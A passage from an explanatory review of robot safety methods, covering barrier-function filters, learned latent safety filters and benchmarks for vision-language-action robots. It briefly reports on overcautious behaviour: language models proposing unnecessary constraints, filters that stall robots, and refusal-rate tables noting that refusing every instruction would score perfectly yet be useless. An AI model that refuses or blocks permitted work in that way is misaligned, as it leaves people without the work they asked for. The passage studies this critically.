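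### Commands that arrive late

The invariance theorem assumes that the controller updates its command continuously. A real controller computes a command, holds it for a fixed period and then measures again. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) points out that satisfying the inequality only when the controller measures isn't enough for safety.

High gains make this worse. Suppose the example arm's controller updates every 0.1 s, its brakes act instantly and its gain is 20 per second. At 0.30 m from the person and 1 m/s, h is 0.05 m and the filter requires no braking. By the next measurement, the arm is 0.20 m away and can no longer stop in time. Hsu and colleagues therefore require the gain to be smaller than one divided by the update period (here, less than 10 per second).

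*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* adds a margin to the inequality to cover what may happen between measurements. The margin is meant to be small, because a larger one requires stronger corrections. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) replaces the inequality with a condition on each held command, which also guarantees safety between measurements.

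A reaction time requires a further correction because the robot's state changes before the command takes effect. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) describes a method that stores the commands that have yet to act and uses them to predict the state when the new command takes effect. For the arm at 0.35 m and 1 m/s, the filter would predict a distance of 0.25 m, find that h will be zero, and order full braking immediately instead of braking at 1.6 m/s². The prediction's accuracy depends on the model and the estimate of the delay, so a designer would still want some extra distance.

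### Robots that stop for no good reason

A filter can keep a robot safe and still leave it stuck. Suppose the arm can move in any direction and its policy steers straight at a target behind a wide, flat box. The filter removes the part of each command that points into the box, and the rest moves the tool along the surface to the point nearest the target. There the whole command points into the box, so the filter removes all of it and the tool stops. The robot stays within every limit, and the quadratic program has a solution at every step. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies such unwanted resting points, as well as filtered motions that circle forever or run off without bound.

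The filter can't solve this because it checks only the next command. A planner that plans the whole route can take the tool round the box. Kim describes planners that use the barrier inequality to discard unsafe states or stretches of a route, so that the filter should rarely have to intervene later. But if the barrier is too conservative, such a planner may find no route even when one exists.

Making a filter robust to uncertainty also tends to make it more cautious. Cosner (2025), in *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty*, notes that barrier methods usually assume a perfectly known model and state, which real robots rarely have. Versions that guarantee safety for all errors up to a stated size often make the robot much less effective. Cosner used machine learning to reduce the uncertainty, though this may sacrifice the formal guarantee. Cosner also developed probabilistic guarantees for disturbances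 with no fixed limit and applied these methods to several robots, including a walking humanoid and a drone carrying a hanging load. The thesis shows that building the barrier into a predictive controller, instead of using a separate filter, can improve both safety and performance.

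## Adding a safety filter to a learned robot policy

The filters in the previous section require the distance to the person and the speed of the arm. A vision-language-action model (VLA) doesn't output the positions of the objects around the robot, so a filter for such a policy needs its own way of locating whatever the robot must not touch. The filter also has to account for the instruction, since the robot can't pick up a bowl that the filter treats as an obstacle.

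### From a camera image to a corrected motion

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety filter called AEGIS. Suppose a robot has to pick up a black bowl and a milk carton is in the way. A vision-language model, a neural network that can answer questions about images, receives the instruction and a picture of the scene and names the one object most likely to obstruct the robot. A second network finds the carton in the picture and draws a box around it. Two depth cameras measure the distance to the surface at each pixel, which turns the contents of the box into a cloud of 3D points. To remove stray points, the software discards the 20% farthest from the centre and keeps the largest cluster among the rest.

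AEGIS then fits the smallest possible ellipsoid, a stretched or flattened sphere, around these points. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper. The control barrier function h is the gap between the two. The software computes this gap as the greatest distance to the obstacle from any plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid and separates it from the obstacle.

Twenty times a second, a quadratic program finds the command closest to the VLA's own among those that satisfy dh/dt ≥ −10h. Each solution takes about 0.4 ms, less than 2% of the control cycle, and the VLA needs no retraining. The gain of 10 per second is half the maximum that Hsu and colleagues' rule allows at this update rate.

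### Collisions despite a theorem

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a stove. Each of the 16 tasks has two versions, one with an obstacle near the target object and one with an obstacle in the robot's path. Each of these 32 scenarios has 50 episodes with different object positions, for a total of 1,600 episodes. The released code counts a collision once the obstacle has moved more than 1 mm (Agarwal, 2026, *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*).

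With the VLA π0.5, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unfiltered robot often knocked over obstacles that then hid the object it needed. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. When the robot could move its gripper but not rotate it, 77.9% of filtered episodes were collision-free and 68.1% succeeded.

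Hu and colleagues also prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, provided that the system identifies the obstacle correctly, locates it accurately and encloses both it and the gripper completely. They attribute most of the collisions, which occurred in 31.1% of episodes, to perception errors that violate these assumptions, such as naming the wrong object or underestimating its size. Discarding a fifth of the points can also violate an assumption, for example by cutting off the neck of a bottle. The proof covers only the gripper, so the forearm can still hit something.

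Agarwal repeated the test with a different vision-language model and got almost the same collision rate, 30.75%. The robot completed its task without a collision in 49.75% of episodes, compared with 15.1% when it had no filter.

### An arm that can stop instantly

AEGIS also relies on a model without inertia, the kind that Kim's simulations showed to be misleading. If the example arm used AEGIS's condition, with h as the distance p to a person standing still, it could move at up to 10p, which is 1 m/s at 0.10 m from the person. It would cover that distance during its 0.1 s reaction time and hit the person before it began to slow. Even if full braking began instantly, it would hit them at 0.77 m/s.

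The model is more realistic at lower speeds. With 2 m/s² of braking and no reaction time, the example arm could carry out this filter's commands at speeds up to 0.2 m/s. A proof about velocities applies to a real arm only if the arm's motors follow the commanded velocities closely enough. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) states this condition for its own filter, which also commands velocities.

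### Protecting the whole arm

Agarwal's filter adds ellipsoids around the wrist and forearm, bringing the total to five, with one constraint per ellipsoid. With everything else unchanged, this reduced the collision rate on SafeLIBERO from 31.3% to 25.2%. The elbow and upper arm remain unprotected.

Wilkinson and colleagues designed a filter that covers the whole arm and anything it holds. It uses depth sensors to map occupied space, then solves Poisson's equation over the free space. The solution is zero at every obstacle's surface and positive elsewhere in that space, so it can serve as a barrier function for obstacles of any shape. The filter applies the barrier condition at many points on the arm's surface, and enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between these points to protect the gaps.

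When the gripper picks up an object, the filter adds points around that object, so a carried box can't sweep a glass off the table. The guarantee holds only if the map never underestimates an obstacle and the object doesn't slip in the grip. On SafeLIBERO, the filter raised the share of collision-free episodes from 23.1% to 91.2% and also increased task success. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter on a real arm while people and objects moved into its workspace.

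### Keeping up with moving obstacles

AEGIS locates the obstacle once, at the start of an episode, using a vision-language model. Running the model at every step would take too long, so later filters use faster methods to update the obstacle's position.

Agarwal's filter tracks small patches of the camera image and moves the obstacle's ellipsoid with them four times a second. Across six simulated conditions, five with a moving obstacle and one with a stationary one, it reduced the collision rate from 65.6% to 27.3%, compared with 35.7% for AEGIS. The share of tasks completed without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4% with Agarwal's filter. In real trials, a small arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, but it completed fewer tasks with the filter, 11 instead of 13.

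These obstacles moved at 5 cm/s, so they travelled just over 1 cm between updates. A person walking at 1.6 m/s would travel 40 cm in that time, and the barrier condition has no term for the obstacle's speed. If no command satisfies all the constraints, the program carries out the VLA's original command, so the filter provides no protection when the robot may need it most. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

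*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang et al., 2026) presents a faster way to tell the target from the obstacles. A VLA contains many attention heads, components that determine which parts of an image influence its output. In π0.5, one of these heads reliably concentrates on the object the robot is about to approach. At every step, the filter uses this head to identify the target, treats every other object as an obstacle and tracks them all. If the head doesn't clearly single out an object, the filter treats every object as an obstacle. If the filter finds no safe command, it stops the robot.

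Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO. On average, 76% of episodes had a collision without a filter, compared with 27% with their attention-based filter. A simpler filter received exact object outlines from the simulator at the start but never updated them, and 71% of its episodes had a collision. When the obstacles were stationary, so that the outlines stayed accurate, collisions occurred in 21% of episodes with the simpler filter and 27% with the attention-based one.

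### Correcting several actions at once

VLAs usually produce a chunk of several actions at a time. A filter that corrects each action separately can't use the later actions in the chunk to predict a collision, so its corrections may be late and abrupt. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead filters the whole chunk. It optimizes the actions to stay close to the VLA's, change smoothly and satisfy the barrier condition at every step. The optimization can violate that condition at a penalty, so the filter can't guarantee safety. In a real-robot demonstration, a VLA knocked over a bottle while moving a bowl, but avoided the bottle when the filter was added. The paper gives no collision rates for the filter.

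A filter can also correct a chunk while the network is still generating it, as in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026). π0.5 refines random noise into ten actions over ten steps. After each step, the method predicts the gripper's path and calculates the smallest correction that would avoid a collision. The network then continues from the corrected actions and can adapt the rest of the chunk to the detour. On SafeLIBERO, 82.8% of episodes were collision-free and 81.6% succeeded. On the longest tasks, 76.8% succeeded, compared with 43.8% for AEGIS without rotation.

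| Filter | What it protects | How it locates obstacles | Collision-free episodes, without and with filter | Task success, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues (AEGIS) | Gripper | Simulated cameras | 17.1%, 68.9% | 57.8%, 67.5% |
| Agarwal | Gripper, wrist, forearm | Simulated cameras | 16.6%, 73.0% | 60.0%, 60.3% |
| Park and colleagues | Gripper | Simulated cameras | 17.7%, 72.6% | 56.4%, 69.3% |
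| English and colleagues | Gripper | Exact positions from the simulator | 18.7%, 82.8% | 50.9%, 81.6% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Whole arm and held object | Map from depth sensors | 23.1%, 91.2% | Higher with filter |

All five filters were tested with π0.5 and stationary SafeLIBERO obstacles, but even the unfiltered results differ, so small differences between filters mean little. English and colleagues also had the advantage of exact obstacle positions. In Agarwal's tests, a filter that protected only the gripper had collisions in 21.9% of episodes when given exact obstacle shapes and positions, and in 31.3% when it relied on cameras. That 9.4-point difference is larger than English and colleagues' 5-point improvement on AEGIS's collision-free rate without rotation. Their larger gain in task success is stronger evidence for correcting actions while the policy generates them.

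One drawback of filtering whole chunks is that the filter reacts slowly. At 20 actions per second, a chunk of ten lasts half a second, and a person can walk 0.8 m in that time. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore treat the chunk as a path to follow and correct the arm's motion more often than once per chunk. After a detour, the arm tries to return to the path, so small corrections don't add up and carry it farther from the VLA's plan.

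### When the filter confuses the policy

A filter can also cause distribution shift, in which the robot enters situations that the policy never encountered in training, and none of the barrier conditions prevents this. Hu and colleagues observed that AEGIS sometimes lifted the gripper over an obstacle to a height that rarely occurred in the training data. The VLA then behaved erratically and failed to return to its task.

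*SafeDojo* (2026) re-tested AEGIS and found that the filter can reduce task success even as it prevents collisions. The study trained another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, on collision-free demonstrations before adding AEGIS. With the obstacle near the target, the robot avoided collisions in 63.9% of episodes without the filter and 81.5% with it, but task success fell from 52.1% to 32.4%. The share of tasks completed without a collision also fell, from 39.0% to 28.5%. Results were similar with the obstacle in the robot's path.

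On a real arm, the same VLA completed 5 of 50 tasks safely without AEGIS and 8 of 50 with it. Distribution shift may explain the losses in simulation, but the re-test didn't isolate the cause. The re-test does show that AEGIS's benefit depends on the policy. Unfiltered π0.5 hit something in most episodes, so a filter had more collisions to prevent than it would with a policy that had already learned to avoid obstacles.

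Hu and colleagues suggest adding the unfamiliar situations to the training data. Agarwal proposes giving the policy information about the filter's corrections, which current VLAs don't receive.

### Learning from safe demonstrations

Developers can instead try to train the policy itself to be safe. Cui and colleagues' benchmark, LIBERO-Safety, tests how safe a VLA can become through training on safe demonstrations alone. It has 75 simulated tasks in five groups, each with three levels of difficulty. Four groups involve physical safety: grasping objects by a suitable part, working with a person, avoiding obstacles on a table, and avoiding a hand that holds something in mid-air. The fifth tests whether a model refuses unsafe instructions.

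To produce demonstrations, a person marks a few key positions, and planning software computes collision-free paths between them. This took 1.8 minutes of human work per task, compared with 7.4 minutes for steering the robot by hand. Cui and colleagues trained eight VLAs on the resulting 19,664 demonstrations but left out the hardest level, which adds unfamiliar objects, orientations, hand poses or wording. During testing, any forbidden contact or excessive gripping force ended the episode and counted as a failure. The table shows success rates averaged over the three levels of difficulty:

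| Model | Grasping | Working with a person | Obstacles on a table | Hand in mid-air | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 6% | 9% | 10% | 7% | 8% |
| π0 | 28% | 26% | 4% | 3% | 15% |
| UniVLA | 23% | 38% | 36% | 22% | 30% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 38% | 73% | 49% | 51% | 53% |
| VLA-JEPA | 40% | 75% | 50% | 48% | 53% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 44% | 72% | 49% | 52% | 54% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 45% | 78% | 52% | 52% | 57% |
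| π0.5 | 58% | 86% | 59% | 55% | 64% |

Unfamiliar orientations caused the most trouble. In the grasping group, π0.5's success rate fell from 78.7% at the easiest level to 35.3% at the hardest, and OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 50.0% to 1.3%.

Most of the failures Cui and colleagues examined did not involve a collision. The robots often hesitated, swung back and forth until time ran out, or picked up the wrong object. At the hardest level of the hand-avoidance group, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of episodes and collided in 10.0%. A conventional planner that knew the exact position of everything succeeded in 87.0% and never collided.

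The demonstrations made a large difference to collisions. Without any training on the benchmark's tasks, π0.5 collided in 75.7% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 80.3%. After training on demonstrations without obstacles, they still collided in 60.3% and 64.0% of episodes. When Cui and colleagues increased the demonstrations of obstacle avoidance from 50 to 500 per task, collisions at the hardest level of the hand-avoidance group fell from 12.7% to 10.0% for π0.5 and from 20.0% to 11.7% for OpenVLA-OFT.

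Rearranging the objects also made familiar tasks riskier. In the easiest table tasks, π0.5's collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3%, while its success rate fell only from 58.0% to 56.3%. A developer who tracked only task success would probably have missed the additional collisions.

### Refusing unsafe instructions

A filter that prevents collisions can't tell whether the task itself is dangerous. For the fifth group, Cui and colleagues showed two embodied foundation models, which reason about physical scenes but don't move the robot, a picture and an unsafe instruction. They measured how often each model refused:

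| Model | Openly harmful instruction | Hidden physical hazard | Danger that depends on the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| RynnBrain-CoP | 56% | 72% | 36% |

RynnBrain-CoP, which reasons about physical consequences before it answers, did better on the less obvious dangers but still accepted almost two thirds of the instructions whose danger depended on the scene. High refusal rates can be misleading, because a model that refused every instruction would score 100% and be useless.

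Refusing an instruction also doesn't help when a harmless task goes wrong, for example when a robot spills a drink it is carrying. Some researchers address such hazards with filters that work on a neural network's learned internal states.

### Training with a safety budget

Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, can penalize collisions directly. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a VLA to solve

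maximize J_r, subject to J_c ≤ d,

where J_r is the expected total reward for the task, J_c is the expected total cost of unsafe behaviour and d is a safety budget. The budget applies to an average, so the policy can satisfy it and still have occasional collisions. A barrier condition, by contrast, must hold at every moment.

Trial and error with a real robot would cause the collisions that training is supposed to prevent. *SafeDojo* therefore trains the policy inside a world model, a neural network that predicts the video a sequence of actions would produce. For each situation, the policy generates 16 action sequences. One network determines from the predicted video whether the task succeeds, and another estimates the probability of contact at each step. Training favours sequences with a high success reward minus η times a contact penalty, and the weight η rises whenever the average penalty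 exceeds a set limit. The world model and the contact estimator are trained on 1,500 simulated episodes per group of tasks, half of them with collisions, but the finished policy needs only camera images and the instruction.

The table compares the methods on SafeLIBERO with the obstacle near the target. All four start from the same OpenVLA-OFT policy:

| Method | Collision-free | Task success | Success without collision |
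|---|---|---|---|
| Safe demonstrations only | 63.9% | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| AEGIS filter added | 81.5% | 32.4% | 28.5% |
| SafeVLA | 71.3% | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| SafeDojo | 72.8% | 64.5% | 53.3% |

AEGIS prevented the most collisions, while SafeDojo completed the most tasks safely. Some of SafeDojo's advantage came from training with obstacle positions similar to those in the test. When the obstacle stood in the robot's path, a position none of the methods had trained on, SafeDojo completed 49.6% of tasks safely and SafeVLA 49.5%. On a real arm, SafeDojo completed 35 of 50 tasks safely and SafeVLA 18.

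SafeDojo also shows that a policy can meet its safety budget and still have collisions. Its average predicted cost was 0.10, half of the 0.20 allowed, yet more than a quarter of the simulated episodes in the table had a collision. The cost is calculated from the contact probabilities at the riskiest steps, so it doesn't translate directly into a collision rate. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that meeting the budget inside the world model doesn't prove that the robot will meet it in use.

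Safety limits are also harder to change when they are trained into the policy. With a filter, an engineer can increase the minimum distance to a person by changing one number. A trained policy may need new data and more training, followed by new tests, because nobody can determine its safety distance by inspecting the network.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy in simulation with a barrier filter that corrects unsafe actions and a reward that encourages actions needing less correction. The policy also experiences the situations that the corrections lead to, which should reduce distribution shift. After training, a Unitree G1 humanoid avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. Without the filter, the barrier condition no longer constrains the robot's commands, so the policy may still choose an unsafe action in a situation it didn't encounter in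 training. Keeping the filter on would restore that constraint, provided the robot can measure the distances the filter needs.

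## Hazards that cannot be written as a distance

A robot can keep a safe distance from everything around it and still cause harm. It can spill an open bag of sweets by lifting the wrong end, or tip a full cup while carrying it over a laptop. It can hand someone a knife blade first without exceeding any speed or force limit. It can also obey a request to hurt somebody.

Some of these hazards correspond to a region of space once someone has recognised them, so a control barrier function can keep the robot out. Others have no known formula, so researchers train neural networks to detect danger in images or use language models to assess it.

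### Turning common sense into a barrier

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a large language model to find the first kind of hazard. Software builds a 3D map from a depth camera's images and divides it into labelled objects. The language model then answers questions about each object and whatever the robot is holding, such as whether it is unsafe to hold a cup of water above a laptop, whether the robot should take extra care near the laptop, and whether the gripper may rotate.

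If the space above the laptop is unsafe, the software copies the laptop's 3D points to a height beyond the robot's reach and fits a rounded shape around both sets of points, which fills the space over the laptop. The barrier function h is zero on the shape's surface and positive outside it, and a quadratic program corrects the robot's commands as before. Normally h may fall at a rate of up to h². In a demonstration of extra care, the limit was h²/4.

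The rule against tilting the cup is weaker. The program only penalises rotation, so the robot can still tilt the cup if the other constraints leave no better option. The rule also can't prevent a blade-first handover, because it keeps the gripper at its pickup angle wherever the person stands.

People steered a real robot arm through 40 runs with each filter. When the arm carried water near a laptop and books, it broke a rule 59% of the time without a filter and 42% of the time with a filter that only prevented collisions. With the semantic filter, it broke no rules. However, Brunke and colleagues counted violations of rules that the language model had produced, so this result doesn't show that the rules were right.

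Brunke and colleagues tested the rules separately on more than 50 constraints that people had written. The language model found 99% of them, but 40% of the constraints it proposed were unnecessary. Unnecessary constraints are safer than missing ones, but they can block a harmless route. They adjusted their questions to the model until its answers were accurate enough on this test set, so accuracy may be lower in new scenes.

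### Learning what a spill looks like

A spill from a bag of sweets is hard to predict with a formula but easy to recognize in an image. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) use such images to build a latent safety filter, which works on a neural network's internal description of the scene. They tested it on a robot arm handling an open bag of Skittles.

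They first recorded 1,300 sequences of camera images and robot actions. In 1,000, the arm moved at random; in 150, a person made it lift the bag without spilling; and in 150, the sweets fell out. The recordings have to include spills because the filter can only prevent outcomes it can predict.

Next, they trained a world model with two parts. The encoder turns each camera observation into a list of numbers called the latent state, z. For the bag, z has 98,304 numbers. The other part predicts the next latent state from the recent ones and the robot's action.

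People then labelled the images in which sweets had spilled, and a small network learned to distinguish them from the rest. Its output ℓ(z) is positive when nothing has spilled and negative otherwise. This output replaces the distance margin used in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

A spill may be unavoidable before any sweet has left the bag, so the filter also needs a safety value:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(z′) },

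where z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a. A negative V means that the model predicts a spill whatever the robot does. This is the earlier reachability formula without an opponent that chooses the worst disturbance. No grid could cover so many variables, so a reinforcement learning algorithm approximates V inside the world model, where mistakes spill no real sweets. It also trains a safety policy that tries to choose the action with the highest value.

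The finished filter runs 15 times a second. It predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to and computes V there. If V is above 0.3, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.

### Results with cars, blocks and sweets

In one simulation, a car had to steer round an obstacle, a task with a known exact solution. The latent safety policy, which works from images, avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where a perfect controller could. A policy trained the same way but given the car's true position succeeded from 246, so using images lowered the success rate only slightly.

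In a second simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. It was allowed to push or tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one unsafe sequence of 28 steps, the classifier detected a failure only at the last step, when the blocks had fallen, but V turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%.

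For the real bag, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations in which the arm lifted the bag by its closed end. The bag's opening had been sealed inside so that nothing fell out. With an ordinary open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. The filter did not increase spills from a well-trained policy, which spilled a single sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

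### When the world model is wrong

If V were exact, the set of latent states with V ≥ 0 would be controlled-invariant in the world model. That guarantee applies to the real robot only to the extent that the model correctly predicts what the robot and the bag do.

Small errors can add up. Suppose V is exact for the world model, but each real step leaves the robot with a value up to 0.02 lower than predicted. A margin of 0.3 could then disappear in 15 steps, or one second at this filter's speed. An engineer who knew this bound could enlarge the margin. Nakamura and colleagues have no such bound, and they acknowledge that their filter lacks formal assurances because the world model, the classifier and V can all be wrong.

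The kind of error matters too. When the car's world model was trained on data without right turns, the filter became overcautious, classifying states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. In tests with the real arm, the filter still prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but failed with two kinds of M&M's bags. Those bags are stiffer, and Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder identified them as similar bags while the model mispredicted how they would move.

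### Why yes/no labels make a filter react late

A filter that switches to a safety policy can prevent a spill but leave the task unfinished. A barrier filter could instead make a small correction early, if V worked as its barrier function. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows why V fails in this role when it comes from yes/no labels.

The example arm shows the problem. Let it approach a person at top speed, again ignoring the reaction time. One designer uses the distance as the margin, while another uses +1 for "no contact" and −1 for "contact":

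| Distance to person | V from distance | V from yes/no labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.50 m | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.30 m | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.20 m | −0.05 | −1 |

For a controller that acts in steps, the barrier condition requires h after the next step to be at least α times its current value, with α between 0 and 1. When h is based on distance, this slows the arm gradually. With yes/no labels, every command rates as equally safe under the condition until the arm is about 0.25 m away, when only full braking satisfies it.

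The remedy is a margin that changes gradually. Nakamura and colleagues prove that

L_V ≤ L_ℓ × max{ 1, (1 − λ)/(1 − λL_f) },

where L_V and L_ℓ are the steepest slopes of V and ℓ, L_f is the most that a small difference between two states can grow in one step, and λ is a discount factor, just below 1, that gives later steps less weight. A gentle margin therefore leads to a gentle value. The proof requires λL_f to be less than 1. If small differences grow, this rules out values of λ very close to 1, for which V best approximates the true safety value.

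LatentCBF obtains a gentle margin without additional labels. During training, the computer picks a safe latent state and a failed one, chooses a random point on the straight line between them, and penalises ℓ if its slope there differs from a set value. In a simulated car task, this reduced the largest jump in ℓ between two steps by 86%.

LatentCBF also changes the data used to learn V. Earlier filters learned mostly from the safety policy's actions, which might never include grasping the bag, so their estimates for the task policy's actions were poor. LatentCBF uses equal amounts of data from the safety policy and a task policy. At run time, it can score 7,600 possible actions in about 10 ms and chooses the safe one closest to the task policy's action.

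They tested the filters on the Skittles task with 60 runs each, divided among three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting the bag | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, yes/no margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, gentle margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The barrier with the yes/no margin did no better than the switch, as expected from the example arm. All three filters prevented every spill, although 60 runs without a spill are consistent with a spill rate of up to 4.9% at 95% confidence. LatentCBF's remaining stalls all came from one starting position, where its corrections sometimes took the policy into situations the policy had not been trained on.

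### Showing the robot what to avoid

Each of these filters prevents one kind of failure, and preventing another kind normally requires new labels and more training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the failure at run time with a picture. For example, the user can give a sweeping robot a photograph of sweets in one corner of a table to make it keep them out of that corner.

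AnySafe encodes the picture and measures its similarity to the current latent state. A state counts as a failure if the similarity exceeds a threshold. During training, any recorded image may serve as the forbidden one, so the filter learns a value function that takes the picture as an additional input. The world model's own similarity measure was unsuitable because it can be high for two images whose objects are in different places. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained another network to make similarity reflect the objects' positions.

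To test AnySafe on a real arm, researchers replayed 30 recorded sweeping motions that would have brought objects close to the forbidden region. With AnySafe, the objects were too close in less than 2% of the recorded states. The method has learned to handle only pictures like those in its training data, so it may not recognise a new kind of hazard.

### Limiting the share of missed failures

The similarity threshold determines how many failures the filter misses. Agrawal and colleagues set it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to bound an error rate.

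Suppose a user has 99 pairs of images, each pair showing the same failure in two slightly different ways, and accepts a miss rate of 10%. The computer ranks the pairs from most to least similar and sets the threshold at the similarity of the 90th pair. In general, with N pairs and a permitted miss rate α, it sets the threshold using the pair at rank (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up.

If a new failure comes from the same source as the 99 examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90, where the monitor detects it. The 90% figure holds even if the neural network is poor, but the threshold will then be so loose that the monitor raises many false alarms.

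The argument assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that the old examples and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. A change of setting breaks this assumption. If new lamps make every pair of images look less similar, perhaps only 70 of 100 failures will pass the old threshold. The monitor will miss the other 30, and the calculation will not reveal this. The user needs labelled failures from the new setting to restore the bound.

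Exchangeability can also fail even when the lighting stays the same. Successive camera images are nearly identical, so a monitor that misses a failure in one image will probably miss it in the next. The 90% applies to a failure drawn at random, not to every moment of a run. The filter's interventions also change which states the robot visits.

AnySafe's bound covers the similarity measure, but its filter applies the threshold to V, on the assumption that V's errors are small. In a simulated car test with a permitted miss rate of 0.5%, the car entered the forbidden region from 7.6% of the starting states from which it could have stayed out.

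### Stating the hazard in words

A user may find it easier to describe a hazard than to photograph it. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) demonstrates a wheeled robot that can avoid caution tape or a coffee spill when someone mentions it. The robot marks the area on its map and recomputes its safe set as it drives.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, instead train one filter that takes the sentence as an input. The VLA π0.5 combines the camera images, the sentence and the robot's joint readings into a single latent state, and the filter learns its safety value from that. In simulation, the robot had to place a block or wipe a table while avoiding whichever objects the sentence named. The table gives averages over 50 scenes:

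| Task and measure | No filter | Filter with exact positions | Filter with cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a block: collisions | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Placing a block: success | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping: collisions | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping: dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |

The robot still hit an object in almost half of the scenes when the filter knew every position, so poor vision can't explain all the collisions. The filter did respond to the sentence. In the block task, when the controller steered toward an object, the robot hit it in 26% of runs if the object was named and 74% if it wasn't. For objects missing from the filter's training data, the rates were 52% and 60%, so naming the object made much less difference.

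Training such a filter also requires a way to tell when a failure has occurred. Tabbara and colleagues used distances from the simulator, but no such measure exists for a spill or an unstable stack. They therefore tested whether vision-language models could detect failures, using 250 images with a failure and 250 without. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected only 56.4% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6% but also reported a failure in almost two thirds of the safe images.

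### Written rules and the ASIMOV benchmark

Harmful requests require a judgement about the task itself. A developer can write rules in ordinary language and have a language model check each proposed action against them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes how to generate such rules from examples of undesirable situations and amend them automatically when they lead to wrong judgements. It also introduces ASIMOV, a benchmark for the models that apply these rules.

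A rule is useful only if the model understands the scene, as the low refusal rates in Cui and colleagues' tests suggest. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) test this understanding with ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of ASIMOV. Its 319 written scenarios draw on hospital injury reports, such as one about a three-year-old with a grandmother's pill in his mouth. It also has 287 generated videos of accidents and 164 images, each paired with a limit on the robot, such as a maximum lift of 20 kg.

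In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. The best model correctly judged the effect of a proposed action in only 74%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were much worse at recognising risks in videos than in text. When asked to point to objects that the robot could handle within its limits, the models chose a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

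Jindal and colleagues also asked the models for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented each accident. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was as high as 0.75 s. At 1 m/s, the example arm travels 0.75 m in that time, more than twice the distance it needs to stop. Giving the models more time to reason improved their adherence to the robot's limits, but a moving robot can't always wait for them to finish.

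*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's July 2026 model outperformed ER 1.6 and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. In a demonstration, the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person approached and let the robot resume once the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces another version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

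Google DeepMind doesn't rely on this judgement alone. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. The *Gemini Robotics ER 2* model card (2026) prohibits using the model for safety-critical work, including in any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone.

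## Showing that the safety function is reliable enough

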